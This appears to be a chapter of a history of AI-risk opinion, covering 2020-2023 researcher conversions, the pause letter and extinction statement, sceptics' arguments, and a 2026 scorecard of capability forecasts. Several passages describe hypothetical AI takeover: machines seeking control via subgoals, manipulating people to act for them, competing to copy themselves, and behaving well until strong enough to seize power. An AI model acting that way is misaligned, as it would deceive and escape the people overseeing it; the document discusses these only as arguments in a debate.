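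Opinions about policy may have changed more since then. In 2023, 35% of researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% said faster progress would. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The 2023 question was about AI progress in general and the newer one was about the most advanced systems, so the wording may again explain some of the difference.

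## 2020 to 2023: language models and the scientists who changed their minds

Surveyed AI researchers gave much the same median estimate of the chance of catastrophe in 2016 and 2023, but between those years several of the best-known scientists in and around the field publicly changed their minds about the danger. Most said they did so because programs that had learned to predict text were doing things these scientists had not expected to see for decades, if ever.

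### What the language models could do

A *language model* is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text. At each position, it gives every possible next word a probability. If *p* is the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, its error is −log *p*. If the text reads "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1 has an error of 2.3 (using natural logarithms), and one that gave it 0.9 has an error of 0.1. Back-propagation then adjusts the weights, as it did in AlexNet, but nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is the next word in the text.

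Predicting text well can require more than a knowledge of grammar. Ilya Sutskever, by then chief scientist at OpenAI, liked the example of a detective novel that breaks off just before the detective names the murderer. Predicting the name requires having followed the plot.

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had about 175 billion weights and had trained on a large part of the text on the open internet. Unlike AlexNet, which could only sort photographs, GPT-3 could attempt almost any task described to it in English. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing specialist at the University of Texas who spent two years at OpenAI, gave examples in a late 2022 talk, *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. GPT-3 wrote a passable poem about cryptocurrency in the style of Philip Larkin, solved school mathematics problems step by step, and produced essays that he thought would get at least a B in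 most courses. It also gave the confident answer that a two-legged cheetah would beat a four-legged zebra in a race.

In November 2022, ChatGPT let anyone try a newer model for free in a chat window. GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Aaronson noted in *If AI scaling is to be shut down* that GPT-4 did extremely well in the Advanced Placement exams in biology and macroeconomics, which American pupils take for university credit, and that it could alter pictures by editing their source code, though nobody had programmed it to.

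In 2015 Andrew Ng argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs needed far more text than a person does. Language models needed even more text, so he was right that such programs learned inefficiently, but they kept improving. GPT-3 often correctly answered common-sense questions that GPT-2 had got wrong, and its successor got more of them right. This was evidence that the methods that had worked for speech and vision would also work for language and some reasoning. People who had not worried because they thought human-level AI was very far away now had to reconsider.

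GPT-3 was weaker evidence about danger. Aaronson pointed out that it could not form an intention to destroy the world, and that it kept nothing from a conversation once a new one began.

### Hinton

Geoffrey Hinton resigned from Google in the spring of 2023. *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead* (Metz, 2023) reported that a part of him regretted his life's work. The same day, in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton told The Spectator that he had no real regrets, because the decision to work on AI had been wise at the time. Asked what had changed his mind, he said he had been shocked that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny.

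He said that for 49 of his 50 years in research he had believed brains were better than the networks that imitated them. He now suspected the opposite, mainly because digital systems can share what they learn. Many copies of one network can run on different computers, train on different texts, and pool the changes to their weights, so that every copy gains what the others have learned. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections.

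Speech carries about 39 bits of information a second, according to Bengio's *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. If two copies of a network as large as GPT-3 exchange all 175 billion weights at 16 bits each, they pass on 2.8 trillion bits, which would take a person more than 2,000 years to say aloud. Many of those bits would be redundant, so the comparison overstates the machines' advantage in sharing information, but it explains why Hinton thought that machines using the same principles as the brain would soon overtake it.

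He had expected that moment in 30 to 50 years, but he told The Guardian, in an interview that Technology Times reprinted, that he had cut his forecast to between five and 20 years. He would not rule out 100 years, because language models might run out of text to learn from. He thought anyone who felt confident was "crazy".

Most of Hinton's reasons for thinking such machines dangerous predated his own fear of them. According to MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he told a conference in May that a machine able to set its own subgoals would quickly seek more control, as Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. He added that a machine that had read Machiavelli would not need to pull levers itself if it could get people to pull them.

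Hinton also had a reply to Yann LeCun, who had argued in 2019 that AI systems have no survival instinct because they did not evolve. Hinton thought they might begin to evolve. If several AGIs competed, the one that made the most copies of itself would win, and being kind to people might not help it.

When Lazarus pressed him for a probability of disaster, Hinton said that someone with two alternatives and very little understanding should say 50%, which he called a very sloppy summary of Pascal. The argument is poor, because anyone who divides the future into extinction, a lesser disaster and no disaster could use it to get one third. Hinton's figure for the danger mostly expresses ignorance, whereas his change of view about timing rests on something he had observed and could describe.

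### Bengio

Yoshua Bengio changed his mind in stages. He read Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019, and writes that he understood the argument intellectually but still felt good about his own work. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and would probably differ so much from the systems of the time that nobody could yet design safeguards for it.

When ChatGPT appeared, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more struck by how well it did. GPT-4 then made clear progress at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing, and as far as he could tell its makers had mainly added computing power and data. He had also spent two years on his own method for closing that gap. He now estimated five to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

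Bengio came to fear loss of control gradually. In April 2023, he wrote in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he worried mainly about people misusing AI, above all for political manipulation. He said it would be technically wrong to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and he distanced himself from "long-termism", the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. He concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable only after reading more about AI safety.

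That conclusion is the sixth step of Bostrom's argument and was already available in 2014, but by 2023 Bengio expected it to matter sooner. He suspected that he had ignored the danger for years because it hurts to think that one's work may be destructive. He may be right about himself, but a motive for ignoring a danger is not evidence that the danger is real, and he warned people on both sides about their biases. His acknowledgements include David Krueger, the former student who had argued with him about this by email years before.

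### Hofstadter and Aaronson

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, his 1979 book on minds and self-reference. *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post with a partial transcript of a June 2023 interview, says that he had energetically criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3 and that many people had trusted him on the subject.

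Hofstadter had explained the self as a kind of loop, in which a system perceives and acts on itself. But in a model like GPT-4, signals pass through the layers in one direction only. He said he would never have thought that deep thinking could come out of such a network, and that this showed he was naive. He may have conceded too much, since a language model adds each word it writes to its input before it predicts the next one, which creates a loop through the text.

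Douglas Hofstadter thought it "certainly conceivable" that AI would destroy humanity, according to *Douglas Hoftstadter concerned about AI xrisk*. He was at least as distressed that people might become insignificant beside something they could understand no better than a cockroach understands them. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher and his former doctoral student, had already opened her 2019 book on AI with Hofstadter telling a room of Google engineers that he was terrified. He feared then that shallow programs would produce great music and so cheapen what he most admired in people. By 2023 he had changed his mind more about what neural networks could do, and how soon, than about whether to be afraid.

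Aaronson changed his mind about when superhuman AI might arrive, but not much about how dangerous it would be. In 2009 he had told Yudkowsky on a podcast that it might, for all he knew, be thousands of years away. He abandoned that view during the pandemic, when he saw what language models could do. Yet in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (March 2023), he gave only about a 2% chance that the race to build such systems would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He later joked that 2% was the geometric mean of the roughly 50% that his friends in Yudkowsky's circle considered sane and the roughly 0.1% that his other friends did.

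Aaronson's more serious reason was that he doubted the orthogonality thesis in practice. Education has, on the whole, improved people's aims as well as their abilities, so he thought a machine that had mastered moral philosophy would be unlikely to care only about making paperclips. But people start their education with human feelings, and a machine may not. Aaronson accepted that the paperclip machine was possible, and admitted that his answer was partly the emotional response of someone who had been bullied at school for being clever.

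He did change his mind about whether anyone could usefully work on the problem, because there were now systems to experiment on. He had known Yudkowsky's argument since about 2006 but kept his distance. He thought a science needs either experiments or rigorous mathematics, and the study of AI risk had seemed to have neither.

### What anyone could have foreseen

In December 2023 some of Yudkowsky's admirers were mocking Aaronson for that old podcast. Aaronson replied in *On being wrong about AI* that he went over the mistake every day, but even with hindsight he knew of no principle that would have let him predict what happened. Yudkowsky had seemed to expect that someone would discover a revolutionary key to intelligence. Instead, companies made existing kinds of network much larger, and the networks gained abilities that nobody could have derived from theory.

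Ray Kurzweil had come closest, by projecting the growth of computing power forward and assuming that intelligence would follow. Aaronson had thought this was the stupidest thesis he had ever heard, because Kurzweil had no evidence for that assumption. In 2014 Aaronson had wondered why nobody was training a chatbot on all the text on the internet, but assumed the experts had a good reason.

Aaronson decided that he could have avoided one mistake, which was asking for proof only from people who predicted dramatic change and not from those who expected things to stay the same. Someone who has no idea whether an event is 10, 100 or 1,000 years away, and considers each equally likely, should give it a one-in-three chance of happening within a decade. Aaronson had called himself radically uncertain but acted as if the answer were 1,000 years.

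Specialists had been no better at predicting this progress. In comments under his post, Ernest Davis, an AI researcher at New York University, wrote that in 2010, 2016 and even 2019 he had not foreseen the boom. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, recalled that the theory of 2010 had suggested such progress should be impossible. Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author, thought Kurzweil's predictions were based on little more than exponential curves, but admitted that they had been more accurate than his own.

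All of them were discussing what machines can do. Kurzweil, whose forecasts they thought had been the most accurate, was also among the most optimistic about the outcome, so a good record on timing does not show who is right about the danger.

### From the pause letter to Bletchley

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. In 2015 the signatories had asked only for research. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. It asked whether people should risk "loss of control of our civilization", but also whether they should let machines fill the news with propaganda or take over all the jobs. Bengio, Russell and Elon Musk signed, as did Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the sceptical Asilomar panel.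 Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) counted over 1,100 signatures by 28 March, and by 5 May there were 27,565, but no leading company paused training.

People signed for very different reasons. According to Aaronson, Davis signed, but Davis later put the chance of an AI-driven apocalypse in the next 200 years below 1%. The psychologist Gary Marcus also signed, although he had a low opinion of language models. He later wrote in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* that Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake.

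Aaronson did not sign the letter. He asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know when it was safe to resume. He could not see how people who had called GPT a worthless parrot could now call it an existential danger. One friend, long sceptical of doom, told him that researchers kept writing safety papers about a model only for OpenAI to replace it. Aaronson concluded that six months was just long enough to get a paper into a conference, though it might not save civilisation.

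A few days after the letter, 19 current and former leaders of the AAAI published their own warning about AI's risks. Eric Horvitz, who had convened the Asilomar panel, was one of them.

On 29 March TIME published an article by Yudkowsky, who thought a six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres that violated it, and wrote that otherwise the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". In a Slashdot discussion of the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, one reader objected that AI tools "cannot do things" and only produce text or images when asked.

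The next day Peter Doocy of Fox News read the line about everyone dying to the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, and asked whether she agreed that it did not sound good. People in the briefing room laughed. Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery and then said that the government had a process for dealing with the risks of AI.

Hinton's resignation became public on 1 May. He told The Guardian that by the end of that week Senators Bernie Sanders and Chuck Schumer, Musk and the White House all wanted to talk to him.

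On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation run by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people working in AI signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the last three of whom headed their companies. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, but none from Meta did, according to *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs, top academics*. Krueger, by then an assistant professor at Cambridge, is listed as a signatory in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*.

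DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes a preamble in which the organisers explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a short statement might help. The statement was short enough for people to sign without agreeing on a probability, a date or a remedy, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign in good conscience alongside someone who put it at 90%. The signatures are therefore weak evidence of how large the signatories thought the danger was, but they do show that hundreds of specialists no longer minded being publicly associated with the word "extinction". Some critics suspected the companies' motives, and this criticism later grew.

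Governments took up the subject in November 2023, when Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where Turing and Good had broken codes during the war. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They agreed to study the risks together but accepted no limits on what anyone could build. Britain also asked Bengio to lead an international scientific report on AI safety.

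### Researchers who were not persuaded

LeCun was now chief AI scientist at Meta, the new name of Facebook's parent company. He did not sign the pause letter, and said publicly that he disagreed with its premise. Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* wrongly reported that he had signed it.

He thought language models were a dead end on the way to human-level AI, because they learned about the world only from text and could not plan. In talks that year he gave a mathematical argument. Suppose each word a model writes has a probability *e* of making the answer wrong, and the model can never recover. The chance that an answer of *n* words is still right is then (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With *e* at 1%, that is 37% after 100 words and less than 1% after 500. The argument assumes that errors are independent and cannot be corrected, so it does not apply to a model that can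 correct its mistakes.

LeCun also rejected the danger itself. He told MIT Technology Review that he completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate people "simply because they are smarter", and that he expected smarter machines to bring a new renaissance. He told the BBC that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking someone in 1930, before anyone had built a turbojet, how to make one safe. He thought engineers would make AI safe as they developed it, as they had with jet engines. The comparison is fair if early failures are small and people can learn from them, but Bengio feared that the first serious failure might be impossible to correct.

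Ng called the pause a terrible idea and discussed it with LeCun in an online broadcast in April. He saw no realistic way to carry it out unless governments stepped in, and he thought governments should not halt a technology they did not understand. On the day of the extinction statement, he listed pandemics, climate change and asteroids as the real threats to large parts of humanity. He said AI would be a key part of the solution to each, so people who wanted humanity to survive should want it to advance faster.

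Ng then asked people who were worried to explain how AI could kill everyone. He found their answers vague, and said that many amounted to saying it could happen. He wrote that he could not prove it wouldn't, but that he also could not prove that radio signals from Earth wouldn't lead aliens to wipe us out. In June he and Hinton recorded a friendly conversation in which they agreed that researchers needed to reach some consensus on the risks, and that language models do understand something of the world. Ng therefore accepted much of what had alarmed Hinton, but still did not see how it led to extinction. His demand for a mechanism is reasonable, but Bostrom's supporters would reply that a chess player who loses to a stronger opponent usually can't say in advance which moves will beat him.

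Mitchell, unlike her former teacher Hofstadter, doubted that the new systems were as capable as they looked. When people reported that ChatGPT had passed professional exams, she reworded a business-school question it had answered well, and it got the new version wrong. Examiners assume that a person who can answer one question can answer similar ones, but this may not be true of a program trained on an enormous number of exam questions. She tested only one question, but her objection applied to many of the results that impressed others that spring.

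In June Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Max Tegmark in Toronto on whether AI research poses an existential threat. Mitchell argued that a machine smarter than people in every respect would have the common sense to know why they asked it to fix the climate, and that they would prefer to survive. Russell had already answered the same argument from Rodney Brooks by saying that the machine might know these things and not care. Mitchell also thought that speculation about extinction took attention from the harm AI was already doing. About two thirds of the audience agreed with the motion before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterwards.

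Others disagreed with particular steps. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, questioned the scenario in which a machine behaves perfectly until it is strong enough to seize power. In a comment on Aaronson's post, he wrote that no existing AI does anything perfectly, and that programs still made embarrassing mistakes with photographs a decade after AlexNet. If that remained true, people would probably see clumsy attempts to seize power first. Henry Kautz, a former president of the AAAI, feared a government pause more than the dangers it was meant to prevent. He expected it to turn into years of lost funding in America and Europe while China carried on.

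### Why people listened to Hinton

Yudkowsky had been giving versions of this warning for more than twenty years. People laughed when a reporter quoted him at the White House. About five weeks later, the White House was trying to reach Hinton.

Yudkowsky wanted a worldwide shutdown backed by military force, while Hinton said he had no solution and opposed the pause because he thought China would not join it. Officials risk much less by meeting a worried scientist than by discussing bombing data centres, so what each man said partly explains why officials received them differently.

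Expertise also helps explain why scientists like Hinton were taken seriously. The Associated Press' *‘Godfather of AI’ leaves Google, warns of tech’s dangers* (2023) noted that many famous people, from Musk to the 99-year-old Henry Kissinger, were sounding alarms, but that insiders were getting particular attention. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, Joshua Rothman of The New Yorker said Hinton was important because he had believed in neural networks when nobody thought they would work, and had been right. Hinton himself told The Guardian that he wanted people who "actually understand the details" to study the problem, and not just philosophers, politicians and policy specialists. This distinction left little room for the philosophers and self-taught writers who had developed the arguments he was now repeating.

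He also seemed to be speaking against his own interest, which is good evidence of sincerity, though a sincere person can still be wrong. He was giving up a post at Google and casting doubt on his life's work. The sacrifice was real but limited, because he was 75, found technical work harder than before, and named his age as one reason for leaving. Another reason was that his praise for Google's conduct would be more credible if Google no longer paid him.

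A change of mind also provides information that a lifelong conviction does not. Another warning from someone who would warn of disaster whether or not it was coming should not alter anyone's estimate of the risk. Hinton had stayed calm for decades, so something must have changed his mind, but the evidence that did so was largely public. Anyone who had already taken account of ChatGPT and GPT-4 should not count them again because they had impressed Hinton. He and Bengio were also not entirely independent witnesses, since they had worked together for years and Bengio cited a talk of Hinton's among his reasons.

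ChatGPT also let readers test for themselves what machines could do before deciding whether to take Hinton seriously, which Yudkowsky's readers in 2005 had no way to do.

The main objection to deferring to these scientists is that people who can build a neural network do not necessarily know how it will affect the world. Hinton's record supports this objection. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, but hospitals still needed radiologists in 2023. By his own account, he had also been wrong for most of his career about how networks compared with brains. LeCun, who had the same expertise and had won the same prize, came to the opposite conclusion. The objection applies equally to LeCun and Ng, because their reassurances were also forecasts.

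Bengio accepted the point. He wrote that AI researchers are used to running experiments, but that no one has statistics on machines smarter than people, so they have to reason more like social scientists. He thought they should still take precautions, and cited the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. In 1939 Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and prepare. That March, Szilard and Walter Zinn tested the idea in a laboratory and detected the extra neutrons that a chain reaction needs, but in 2023 nobody had a comparable test for loss of control.

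## How the sceptics' predictions turned out

Several capability sceptics made predictions about what machines would be able to do that were specific enough to check, whereas nobody has devised a test for loss of control. A failed prediction does not always ruin a reputation. Herbert Simon's forecasts from the 1950s failed badly, and he later won a Nobel Prize. The claim that the sceptics came to look like cranks is therefore about both their predictions and what later happened to them.

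### What AI can do in late 2026

According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, appeared during a ten-day period in November 2026. In the same period, AI systems settled a basic question about algebra by proving that the permanent of a table of numbers is far harder to compute than its close relative, the determinant. Lance Fortnow, who wrote in 2009 that no machine could achieve human reasoning, called the result about the permanent the most important of the year so far in computational complexity. A 16-year-old pupil solved some smaller conjectures with AI programs on her laptop. People still chose the problems and suggested the first approaches.

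Hardly anyone in the field had expected AI to solve a famous open problem so soon. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers were asked when AI would solve one, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). AI seems to have solved one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. In November, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven.

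For software, the usual measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. It comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which times skilled people on a large set of tasks and then gives the same tasks to the model. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons double about every 3.6 months, a pace that makes them grow tenfold in a year. Headlines tend to leave out the words "half the time", as in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

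The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3, so a reported 20 hours might be 9 or 46. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If he is right, the chart understates how much harder the later gains were than some of the early ones.

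### The predictions

Gary Marcus, Rodney Brooks and Yann LeCun have been the best-known sceptics about AI's capabilities in the deep-learning era. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, bet money on his doubts. The table also includes Shane Legg and Eliezer Yudkowsky because people who expected powerful machines made predictions that can turn out wrong too.

| Who and when | Prediction | Late 2026 |
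|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2012 | Deep learning has no obvious way to do logical inference | Refuted |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning is hitting a wall | Refuted as a forecast; partly right about scale alone |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robot as intelligent and attentive as a dog before 2048 | Open |
| LeCun, 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with the table it sits on | Refuted |
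| LeCun, 2023 | Language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI | Open |
| Caplan, 2023 | No AI will get A's on five of his six exams by January 2029 | Refuted in substance within months |
| Legg, 2009 | Even chance of AGI by 2028 | Open |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Refuted |

### Marcus and the wall

A few weeks after AlexNet's victory, Marcus wrote *Is "Deep Learning" a Revolution in Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) for The New Yorker. He thought deep learning was only part of what intelligent machines would need. He wrote that it could not represent causes and would probably struggle with abstract ideas such as "sibling". His 2018 paper *Deep Learning* raised ten concerns about the approach and suggested that it might be nearing a wall. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), published in Nautilus, he thought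 the field might already have reached it.

In 2022 Marcus criticised the *scaling laws* that OpenAI researchers had published two years earlier. The researchers had found that a language model's error in predicting the next word falls smoothly as the model, its data and its computing power grow. With computing power *C*, the error was roughly proportional to *C* to the power −0.05, so ten times the computing power cut it by about 11%. Marcus replied that this was an observed trend which could stop at any time, as Moore's law about computer chips arguably had. He also argued that predicting words was the wrong thing to measure. When he and Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice, it wrote that the person drank the mixture and died.

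His point about measurement was a good one, because the formula doesn't predict what a model with an 11% lower error will be able to do, and it might have been very little more. But GPT-4 appeared a year after the essay, and a reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out that it was a large advance on GPT-3. Looking back after two years, Marcus wrote in *deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges* that he would raise the same concerns again. He later told Communications of the ACM that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" for language models. By then, several other people in the field had begun to agree with it. The slowdown they expected did not come, and Todd describes faster progress since 2024 than before.

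A narrower version of Marcus's claim, that scale alone would not be enough, has held up much better, as companies did add other methods. Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, lists four sources of recent progress: *pretraining* on text, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, letting models work for longer before they answer, and surrounding them with software that lets them use tools and act in many steps.

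Marcus proposed combining neural networks with the explicit symbols and rules of older AI. He argued for this in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018), and in 2022 he counted AlphaGo as an example because it searched through a tree of moves. By that standard the systems behind the new proofs are also hybrids, because a program that follows strict logical rules checks each step. But a neural network finds the proofs. Finding proofs is one of the clearest cases of logical inference, which Marcus had said in 2012 such networks had no obvious way to do. His prediction is true if "hybrid" includes even a network that uses a calculator, but so broad a definition makes the prediction less interesting.

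In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict that AI would soon succeed with major mathematical problems. Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy", but it came true in little more than a year.

Some of his predictions can't be judged yet. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, who reviewed Bostrom's book, about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. Turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check now looks easy, but the list also includes writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, which looks hard.

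### Brooks's scorecards

Of the sceptics, Brooks has kept the most careful record of his predictions. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has scored them publicly every January since. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year. Such a prediction is correct if the event has not happened before that year, so anyone who expects slow progress will get credit for many events that did not happen.

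One of his predictions nearly failed. He predicted that a conversational program that could keep track of a long exchange without obvious repetition would appear in a laboratory no earlier than 2023, and as a product in 2025. ChatGPT was released to the public at the end of November 2022. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) has a heading in its contents list for what he nearly got wrong and another for what he missed and was surprised by.

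Later in 2026 Brooks retired the tables because few dates were left to come due and many things had gone in directions that nobody had expected (Brooks, 2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*). He replaced them with five broader predictions that run to January 2036. One is that only Waymo and Zoox will matter to the fate of self-driving cars in the United States (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026*). Another is that the hands of any robot on sale will remain far clumsier than human hands. Both predictions are still open, and they concern machines in the physical world, where his forecasts have always been better grounded than his guesses about developments centuries away.

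### LeCun and the table

In January 2022 LeCun told an interviewer that language models would never learn some things, such as the fact that an object on a table moves when you push the table. He believed that no text explained this, because everybody knows it, so a model trained only on text could not learn it, however large it was. Within about a year, language models were getting this example right. Evidently, people had written enough about similar situations for a model to work it out.

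His argument that errors accumulate until long answers fail did no better. Long machine-checked proofs written by language models are an especially clear counterexample, because a single uncorrected mistake would make the check fail.

LeCun's larger claim, that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, is harder to judge. The leading models now learn from images as well as text, and much of their training rewards them for solving problems. LeCun can fairly argue that these are no longer the systems he criticised, and his opponents can just as fairly argue that work on language models keeps finding new ways forward. LeCun left Meta and in 2026 founded a company to build *world models*, systems that learn to predict how a physical scene will change. If they overtake the descendants of ChatGPT, he will have been right about neural networks for a second time when most of the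 field was wrong.

### Caplan's exams

Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his autumn 2022 course in labour economics, and it earned a D. He was so unimpressed that he made a bet with Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. By 30 January 2029, Caplan would give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, allow it one attempt at each, and mark its answers as he would a student's. Barnett would win if it got A's on at least five. Caplan reasoned that at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised, and enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria.

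Three months later GPT-4 took the same exam and scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-highest mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan admitted to surprise and "no small dismay". He suspected that the model had seen the answers on his blog, although friends told him it hadn't, so he gave it an exam it could not have seen. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, which opens with the Bible's story of doubting Thomas, reports that the model scored 74 out of 90, where 50 was enough for an A.

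The bet required A's on five out of six exams, and AI had earned only two. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett was not yet sure that he had won. But the models of 2026 are so much better that the formal terms hardly matter. Caplan reasonably started from the base rate, but he was wrong to bet six years ahead on the basis of one D when language models were improving quickly.

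### The other side's record

Legg has held since 2009 that there is an even chance of AGI by 2028. Late in November 2026 he put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50%, and gave 65% as a provisional figure. The Decoder reports that, on his scale, full AGI would follow three to six years later. The distinction between minimal and full AGI is newer than the forecast and makes the forecast easier to fulfil. People may not agree on when to score it. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, already describes Claude Fable 5.2 as "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI".

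No single outcome can refute a 50% forecast, but it can show whether that forecast did better or worse than someone else's. Forecasts can be scored with −log *p*, the same error measure companies use to train language models, where *p* is the probability given to what actually happened and lower scores are better. Suppose a doubter in 2009 gave AGI by 2028 a 2% chance.

| | Legg (50%) | Doubter (2%) |
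|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by 2028 | 0.69 | 3.91 |
| It does not | 0.69 | 0.02 |

If AGI fails to arrive, a confident doubter scores 0.67 better than someone who said they did not know, but if it arrives, the doubter scores 3.22 worse. The sceptics who said "never" or "not for centuries" therefore took the bigger risk.

Yudkowsky's early record is poor. In 2001 his institute guessed that the AI it hoped to build would surpass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010, but it built no such AI. In 2008 he mocked researchers who expected a network to become intelligent because it was built a bit like a brain. He was right that the resemblance was a bad reason, but four years later neural networks took over the field. He has since done better at least once. When he and Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, compared odds on AI reaching gold-medal standard at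 the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, Christiano said 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. A Google DeepMind system reached that standard, scoring 35 points out of 42.

The forecast of that medal is the only one of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) that came true. The other four were too optimistic about AI: Geoffrey Hinton on radiologists, Elon Musk on a machine smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman on AI agents joining the workforce that year, and Dario Amodei on AI writing 90% of code. But the site picks the most prominent predictions, which tend to be extreme.

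Todd compared larger groups of forecasters over 18 months and found the opposite. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic. When they said "six months", a forecast of six to 18 months would have done well. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% in September. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that many readers thought wildly fast, has been among the more accurate forecasts, with events moving at 70 to 90% of its pace.

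Sceptics who expected slow progress made the same mistake as most experts and nearly all professional forecasters, though the sceptics sounded more certain. Scott Aaronson also made this mistake and has publicly regretted it.

Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative. The November figure was 27 hours. METR had changed the tasks by then, so the comparison is loose, but her January forecast may turn out to be more accurate than she thought in March.

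### Where the doubters still have a point

In February 2026 a researcher at Epoch AI tried to get AI to do his job, and the AI failed every task. Epoch then built a larger set of tasks from work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results as it would mark an employee's. In October the two leading models averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%.

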